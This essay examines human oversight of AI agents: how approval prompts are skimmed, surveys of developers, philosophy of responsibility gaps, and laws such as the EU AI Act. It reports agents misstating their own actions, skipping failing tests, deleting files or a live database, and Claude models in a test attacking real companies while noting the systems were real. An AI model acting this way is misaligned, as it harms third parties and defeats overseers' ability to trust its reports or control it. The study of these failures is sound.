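If a developer answers 100 prompts a day on 250 working days a year, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, then 25 of the year's 25,000 prompts are dangerous. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, but the example shows how much detection rates matter.

| Detection rate | Dangerous commands stopped in a year | Dangerous commands let through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | about 1 | about 24 |
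| 13.6% (all testers) | about 3 | about 22 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | about 4 | about 21 |
| 89% (automated check) | about 22 | about 3 |

At the testers' average rate, a company with 1,000 such developers would let through about 21,600 dangerous commands a year, or about 2,750 with the check. Not all of these would do damage, since there may be a backup or the target may be unimportant.

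People understandably skim. At 30 seconds per prompt, the developer would spend 50 minutes a day reading, or about 208 hours a year. That is more than eight hours for each dangerous command, even if the developer caught them all. The time may be worth spending to protect customers' records, but few people would spend it on a prototype they plan to throw away. The check has a drawback too. The earlier version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be about 100 harmless commands a year for this developer.

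### What developers say they check

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter focused on the command or the title. A third said they had become less careful over time.

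Seventy-seven percent said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort if dangerous requests look unusual. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous, so people may overestimate how reliably they notice unusual requests. Time pressure makes this worse. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

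Some approval requests don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands, so the developer has to open it to know what they are approving.

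Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be more careful than other developers when approving the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues identified 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were most cautious about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% often approved even that without close review.

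Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

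These findings rely on people's own accounts of their habits. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought also isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Still, the findings suggest that neither experience nor awareness of danger is enough to keep people attentive.

### Wanting to be asked

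Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, with an average rating of 4.65 on a five-point scale. They were less concerned when it checked which version of an assignment they should submit, although a mistake there could have done them more harm. Pochampally and colleagues think that people become most cautious when an action is irreversible and visible to others. A simpler explanation is that the agent sent the email itself but only gave advice about the assignment.

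The students also disliked it when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The complaint is reasonable, since a student might not have wanted to send even a good email.

People who want an agent to ask before acting may still approve its actions too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who could write standing rules in advance set most of them to "ask". According to Salerno and colleagues, people then explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the request.

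### Plans, tests and summaries as substitutes

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the code agents produce. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used several substitutes for reading every line. Many treated the plan as a faithful account of how the agent would work. One looked at the plan and the result, and said of everything in between, "I don't care what it does". Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's own summary. In unfamiliar areas, some just trusted the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, thought it looked right, and released it.

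Reports from other users show how each substitute can fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 classes in seven groups.

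| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan that the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action that it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | It takes a major step without asking |
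| Social behaviour | 6.8% | It gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Meeting the target but missing the purpose | 1.9% | It skips the failing tests so that the rest pass |

A plan can help catch a misunderstanding before the work begins, but it is not a reliable record of what the agent did, since departures from the agreed or expected course made up 11.5% of all the failures. Summaries can also be wrong, and false accounts of the agent's own actions made up another 10.3%. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Tests are more objective, but they must be protected from the agent, and they cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test.

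The shares in the table are based on complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People can't post on Reddit about failures they didn't notice, so the table probably understates how common the harder-to-notice classes of failure are. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure they had experienced, only about half described a specific one.

The same 73 people then read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious classes of failure as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They put bypassing security controls among the most serious and least noticeable. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what people notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had not. But anyone who had missed a failure would have reported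 never experiencing it, so the group with experience could include only people who had noticed.

### Two agents that deleted too much

Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk. If a program deleting a folder follows a junction inside it, the program also deletes the files in that other place.

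A person reading a deletion command may see only the name of a folder they are happy to lose. They could look for junctions first, but only if they suspected there were any. Live monitoring would not have helped much either. The agent was deleting about 466 files a second, so someone who took ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost more than 4,600.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports another case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Developers routinely wipe test databases, so a reviewer who also believed this was a test copy could have read the command carefully and still approved it. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed to check which database the agent was connected to, and a prompt that shows only the command may not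 include that.

### The tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic tested the hacking skills of several Claude models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The overseers told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the exercises, knew about the open connection.

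Four models broke into real organisations' systems over seven runs. One found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran. Anthropic wrote in September that the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and that no person took part in the exchange while the models worked.

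The overseers believed they had sealed the environment, so they had no obvious reason to watch every step, but they could have tested the connection before starting. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs live would also have helped reveal the problem sooner. In the logs of all four runs against the company with the shared name, the model wrote at some point that the system was real, yet it carried on. The model that published the package noted early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

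Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. By the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest dated from April, but nobody had looked for such incidents in the records until then. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

The search covered 141,006 runs, too many to read by hand. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 23,500 hours. Anthropic used AI agents for the search, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

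The logs were also easy to misread. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, as their written reasoning repeatedly suggested. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran the model that had published the package and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real, it still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

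An overseer who read only the model's explanations could therefore have been misled in the same way as the investigators. Network traffic records would have been better evidence, because they showed connections to outside addresses regardless of what the model wrote.

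## Who is responsible for an outcome nobody chose?

Nobody at Anthropic meant its models to break into real companies' systems during a test, and the people in charge believed the models couldn't. Office workers can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Ana asks a software agent to "clean up" her team's shared folder. The agent deletes duplicates, empty documents and files nobody has opened for a year. One of the old files is the only copy of her colleague Ben's interview recordings. Neither Ana nor the people who built the agent chose to destroy Ben's work, but he will still want to know who is responsible.

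### Knowledge and control

Moral responsibility traditionally requires knowledge and control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) specifies that the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

Users of an ordinary machine can predict the results of using it from its operating manual, so they can take responsibility for those results. If the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

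Physical distance mainly weakens control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He thinks nobody is responsible for this loss and that society bears it, as it does with other accidents. He then imagines a vehicle that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross and drives into a hole by itself. The technician gave no command that led it there, and the programmer couldn't have known what it would learn on Mars.

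A general order mainly reduces how much the person giving it knows about its consequences. Ana could have stopped the agent at any moment, but "clean up" doesn't mention Ben's recordings, and she may not have known they existed. By contrast, a drone pilot who loses the link just before impact may know exactly what is about to happen but be unable to prevent it.

Ana's ignorance may not excuse her, because she could have asked the agent for a list of files before it deleted anything, or asked her colleagues whether they still needed them.

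### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harms caused by learning machines that nobody controls well enough to answer for. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Together, their arguments run as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of it and enough control over it.
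2. When a machine learns or chooses its own steps, its makers and users sometimes have too little of one or both.
3. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.
5. A war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the people they kill.

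Matthias argues only for the first four steps, and the last two are Sparrow's. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law have to find a way to deal with the gap.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors work and its orders are clear. It kills the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can by definition make choices its programmers didn't predict.

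The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets differs from an inaccurate gun, and that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

Sparrow thinks that a machine can be responsible only if it can be appropriately punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in a way that matters morally. If they did, people would have to care about their deaths as they care about soldiers' deaths, so sending machines to war in place of soldiers would no longer avoid such deaths.

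Sparrow also argues that human approval doesn't fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because a computer has identified an aircraft as hostile. If the computer is wrong, somebody still has to answer for the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but denies that commanders lack it. He says a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if they give it and does not occur if they don't.

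By this definition, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region doesn't control whether it bombs one particular group, because in a similar situation it might bomb another group, or nobody. But the commander does control whether a weapon that might bomb somebody is in the region. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but is clearly responsible.

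The killer wants somebody to die, but the commander may not want any wrongful deaths. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The rescue commander hoped everyone would survive but still has to answer for taking the risk. Whether the rescue commander also deserves blame depends on the evidence available and on whether the risk was reasonable for someone in that role.

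On this view, Ana is responsible for giving an agent that might delete the wrong files access to a shared folder, whether or not she could have predicted which files it would delete. If she knew that agents sometimes delete too much, she took a known risk with other people's work. If the agent showed her a list that included Ben's recordings and she approved it without reading it, she also failed to supervise the agent.

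Himmelreich shows that a lack of control over the particular harm doesn't remove responsibility. But almost anyone who deploys a machine controls the risk in his sense, so this condition rules out few people. Their knowledge then matters more, and here Matthias has a stronger case, because a learning machine could create a danger that nobody had reason to expect. Once an accident becomes widely known, though, people who deploy similar machines can't easily claim that they had no warning.

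The wrongs also differ in seriousness. A pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, while an officer who deployed Sparrow's aircraft might be guilty only of carelessness. That would leave somebody responsible for the risk but nobody guilty of the massacre. This gap is smaller than the one Sparrow describes, though it might matter a great deal to the victims' families.

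### Would a gap be so bad?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he regards holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. This practice includes blame, but also demands for an explanation, an apology or a change in behaviour. Another philosopher, Peter Königs, argues that believers in the gap haven't made clear when it occurs or why it should worry us so much.

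Sparrow answers the second question by arguing that respect for an enemy requires somebody to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. These are good reasons to prefer a weapon for which someone is answerable. But suppose one weapon wrongly kills ten civilians and nobody is to blame, while another wrongly kills a hundred and an officer is to blame. Most civilians would surely rather face the first. Sparrow's requirement is therefore more convincing as one consideration among several than as an absolute condition.

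Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but aren't fully responsible for them. He thinks that when armed children kill civilians, nobody is in control or responsible for the deaths. The comparison arguably helps his critics more, because most people would blame the adults who armed the children, even though those adults didn't control each shot.

### Tracking and tracing

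Campaigners and governments have responded to these worries by demanding "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives this phrase a more exact meaning. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, according to which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the machine as part of the way its users and designers decide and act. It proposes two conditions, and a system has to meet both.

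The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour would have to change too. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was really detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

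Tracking also depends on what people know. Suppose a fuel gauge always shows 10% too much. A crew that knows this can still use it to work out how much fuel is left, but a new crew that doesn't know could run out.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

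The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that judging when to use it is the commander's job, while the commander accepts that job without knowing the limits. Then nobody meets the condition, even though the organisation as a whole has the necessary knowledge.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't obey the laws of war because an unlawful attack would bring a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such a weapon would be under meaningful human control. It would do what the commander wanted, and the commander would clearly be guilty.

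### The deleted recordings

To help find out whether her agent meets the tracking condition, Ana could put two old files in a test folder, one with a copy elsewhere and one without, and ask the agent to clean up. If it deletes both, the fact that one file is irreplaceable makes no difference to what it does. If it keeps the only copy or asks about it, its behaviour responds to that fact, at least in this test.

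The result also depends on whose reasons count. The agent may have responded perfectly to Ana's wish for a tidy folder and not at all to Ben's need for his recordings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say people have to settle this question case by case. Ben's reasons surely count here because the folder is shared. But if Ana thought the folder was hers to manage, she and Ben would also disagree about whether the agent had been under meaningful control.

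Whether the tracing condition is met depends on facts that the record of deletions wouldn't include. In each version below, Ana gives the order and the agent deletes the same file.

| What else is true | Who meets the tracing condition? | Who has most to answer for? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana knew that the agent deleted files permanently and that colleagues kept work in the folder | Ana | Ana, for taking a known risk with their work |
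| The maker told users that deleted files would go to a recycle bin, but they didn't | Perhaps somebody at the maker, but not Ana | The maker, for misleading its users |
| Ana's employer made her use the agent and gave her no way to limit or review deletions | Perhaps the manager who set this up | The employer, for leaving her unable to supervise |
| Ana tested the agent and let it delete only duplicates, but a rare fault made it mistake Ben's file for one | Ana and somebody at the maker, if both understood that such faults could happen | Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but Ana and the maker owe Ben an explanation |

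Ben also took a risk by keeping his only copy in a shared folder. That might reduce any compensation he could fairly ask for, but it didn't give Ana permission to delete his work.

The last version comes closest to a responsibility gap, but it also resembles an ordinary accident. A careful removal company can drop a piano because a strap has a hidden flaw, and the owner may get an apology and a new piano even though nobody did anything wrong. The agent's case is harder mainly because it may be more difficult to find out what went wrong and whether anyone could have prevented it.

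### Oversight exercised in advance

If Ana had to approve every deletion, she would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. If she only looked at the folder afterwards, she would be too late. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, therefore argue that people should exercise more of their oversight before an agent starts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, inspects what the agent did under it, and revises it for the next task. The agenda covers four things, shown here with examples for Ana's folder:

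- the purpose: free some space without losing anyone's work
- the limits of the agent's authority: delete only files that have an identical copy in the folder
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle: keeping colleagues' work matters more than saving space
- conditions for stopping to ask: check with Ana before removing a file that someone else created.

The advantage over checking single actions is clearest when each action looks reasonable. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have agreed to neglect her students, but she could approve every refusal without noticing the pattern. An agenda that mentioned her duty to supervise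 students, together with a weekly review of the refusals, could correct this.

Baum and colleagues pair this method with what they call strict moral answerability. Those affected by an agent are owed an explanation by the person in charge, even if that person wasn't at fault, because he or she had a chance to take precautions beforehand. Ana could give Ben a justification, by showing that what she did was right, or an excuse, by admitting a mistake that nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid. If she has neither, she is open to blame. Ben is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent deleted his file.

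Responsibility depends on what failed. The person who set the agenda is responsible for incomplete instructions and skipped inspections. The provider is responsible if the agent ignores a clear instruction, or if the product can't turn the instruction into something the agent can follow. Both may be fully responsible for the same harm, so Baum and colleagues expect a surplus of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

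This solution works partly because it sets a lower bar for responsibility than Sparrow did. He wanted to know whom we could justly put on trial, and a duty to explain doesn't give us such a person. Baum and colleagues also treat compensation as a separate question. Even so, an explanation and a change of practice may be much of what Ben wants, and Ana can provide both without being guilty of anything.

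People have to keep inspecting, which is difficult in practice. Developers who skim permission prompts may skim weekly reports too. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the documents could become "oversight theatre", which makes a system look controlled when it isn't. They also say that their account doesn't yet cover several people sharing oversight of an agent, which is how many offices would use one. They think people should put off using a high-risk system if it can't follow an agenda or show whether it did. Their argument is philosophical, so experiments still need to test whether agendas prevent harm.

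### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone a moral crumple zone if they take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

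One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators believed that a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. But the light only showed whether the control system was signalling the valve to open, and the valve was stuck open. Blaming only the operators leaves out the people who designed the panel.

An attempt to prevent a responsibility gap can produce a moral crumple zone. An organisation may require a person to approve each action so that somebody is responsible, but give that person too little time or information to judge it. The officer who described himself as a "stamp of approval" for targets in Gaza would be in this position if he had no power to slow the process.

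The Tempe safety driver only partly fits the description, because she had more control than the operators who had a misleading light on their panel. Blaming her isn't unfair in itself, but treating her failure as the whole explanation would be.

How other people perform in the same job can help distinguish a personal failure from a badly designed role. A developer who approves a dangerous command at work may have done no worse than most of Anthropic's paid testers. A common mistake can still be a personal failure, but an employer who knows about it can't reasonably rely on each new person to avoid it.

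### How observers divide the blame

Observers may be inclined to blame the person rather than the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that processed loan applications and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a second person. The story didn't make clear which of them had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100, with higher numbers giving more to the first person. In some versions, participants imagined that they were this person.

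| Experiment | Whom participants judged, and for what | Teamed with AI | Teamed with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves, for discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee, for falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 (same group) | An employee, for a filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves, for loans that customers couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
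| 4 (601 people) | An employee, for discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 (same group) | Themselves, for discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the person 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. They did this even when judging themselves, although people usually try to avoid blame. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference.

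Nyilasy and colleagues think people see AI as less autonomous than a human colleague because it works within limits that others have set. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point rise in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the person as more autonomous to justify the blame. The researchers also didn't register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, though the consistency across four experiments makes chance an unlikely explanation.

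The participants didn't entirely excuse the machine. In the first experiment, the average answer with an AI teammate was still slightly below the middle of the scale. Answers also varied more when the teammate was an AI, which suggests that people disagree about how to treat such cases. When both teammates are human and the story gives no reason to favor either, an even split is the obvious answer.

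These results fit Elish's idea but don't show that the participants were unfair. A machine can't meaningfully apologise to a customer or learn to be ashamed of discrimination, so it may be right to give the person a larger share. The sliders also covered only the two members of the team, so participants couldn't blame the bank's managers or the company that made the AI, the parties that a moral crumple zone protects.

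The results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person, but the situations differ. In the earlier research, a person handed over a decision, while the bank employee worked alongside the AI. A developer who uses a software agent does some of both, so observers might judge the developer harshly or leniently depending on how someone describes the arrangement.

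### Command responsibility

Armies can already hold people responsible for acts they neither carried out nor ordered. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty in connection with crimes by subordinates if the commander had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The commander doesn't have to be nearby or control each act. US Army policy goes further as a matter of military duty, and Himmelreich quotes its rule that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do".

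In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members, so it can also assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This fits Himmelreich's argument about risk, because an officer who decides where to send a weapon and how to limit and supervise it makes choices that other people can judge.

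The comparison with human subordinates is weaker in other respects. A soldier who commits a war crime can stand trial alongside the commander, whose guilt does not replace the soldier's. When a machine does the same thing, any blame has to fall on people, and the commander may be the only one who can easily be held responsible. The doctrine in its usual form also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. A machine has no criminal intent, so strictly speaking there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

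Soldiers can also correct their commander's mistakes. They can ask what an order means, point out that the people in a building have surrendered, or refuse to fire. Baum and colleagues explain that managers similarly rely on employees to absorb an organisation's values through training and experience, and can ask them whether they understand why a task matters. A software agent can answer the same question fluently, but its answer is less reliable evidence of how it will behave than an employee's, as the investigators of Anthropic's security tests found.

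Punishing a machine deters nobody, so a commander loses the effect that punishing one soldier may have on others. The commander can withdraw the machine, report the fault and insist on a repair, but these steps only partly replace punishment. If every machine runs the same software, one repair may prevent the error in all of them, which a court martial cannot do among soldiers.

The hardest duty to transfer is the duty to understand a system before using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it could obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. Few generals could answer all of these questions without the manufacturer's help. Most office workers know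 even less about how their agents work and have no staff to ask.

These difficulties could give commanders an excuse. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgement, especially when they believe that hesitation could lose a war. A strict duty to know would make this excuse harder to use, but if nobody could fulfil that duty, the commander would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not control.

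The doctrine is therefore most useful as a model for the overseer's own duties, which are to learn what the machine can do, limit it, watch for trouble and act when something goes wrong. Overseers who neglect these duties deserve blame for the neglect, even though the machine is not a soldier. But they should have these duties only to the extent that they have the power to carry them out. If Ana's employer won't let her see or restrict what the agent deletes, the manager who made that decision has taken over the duty to protect Ben's files.

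## What does the law demand of the person in charge?

A legal duty can fall on the overseer, the organisation that deploys a system or the company that made it. When the agent deleted Ben's recordings, Ana, her employer and the developer might each have broken a different rule, or none may have broken any. Several of the newest rules on automated systems do not apply yet.

| Rule | Who carries the main duty | Position in December 2026 |
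|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The maker, which must design the system so that people can oversee it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deploying organisation, which must choose and equip the overseers | Applies from the same dates |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials who develop and approve weapons, and those who use them | 2023 text, with a revision due in September 2026 |
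| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system, or a licensed operator | Passed, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| Germany's remote driving ordinance | The remote driver and the vehicle's keeper | In force since December 2025, as a five-year trial |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In force since January 2026 |

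### The European AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an agent that fixes a shop's payment page normally isn't. The Act excludes military systems. For cars, it only requires the EU's separate vehicle rules to take its oversight requirements into account.

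Article 14 is about design. The maker must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
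- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Suppose an employer uses a program to rank 500 job applicants. The maker could supply a manual, show the main reasons for each score and let the recruiter restore a rejected applicant. A recruiter with four hours would still have only 29 seconds for each person. The item on automation bias may not make up for this lack of time, since developers who knew of incidents involving agents were no more careful about approving actions than those who didn't.

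Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires deployers, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The article doesn't mention review time, though a regulator could reasonably treat 29 seconds per applicant as a lack of support.

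Neither article puts a duty on an employee who does the oversight. Makers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The employee might still face discipline at work or a claim under another law.

Article 14 generally requires only that people be able to check a system's results, but for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, it requires them to do the check. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If both tend to err on the same blurred photographs, the second check adds much less.

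These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a recruiter can't rely on Article 26 to demand training or authority from an employer.

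### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Pentagon kept it in the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to make the directive clearer.

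The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target and sets no minimum time for a decision, but it does require a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area that the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its display must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. A clearer display might have prevented the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, which followed a misunderstood order.

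Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, which would cover a Patriot battery shooting at missiles. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Under this second exemption, a person's approval counts legally even if it is hasty. If software proposes 300 targets a day and an officer accepts each one after 20 seconds, the weapon that strikes them can still count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also treat targeting software as a weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This wider definition would still leave out software whose proposals need an officer's approval.

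An article in War on the Rocks defends the emphasis on judgment over talk of "the loop". It argues that the phrase implies continuous supervision, which even conventional weapons don't have, and that the important decision comes before a person deploys the weapon. This fairly describes a cruise missile. But deciding in advance also means the commander has to understand beforehand how the weapon will behave, and the directive leaves open how much understanding is enough.

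On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later, worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, so the rules described here may have changed since.

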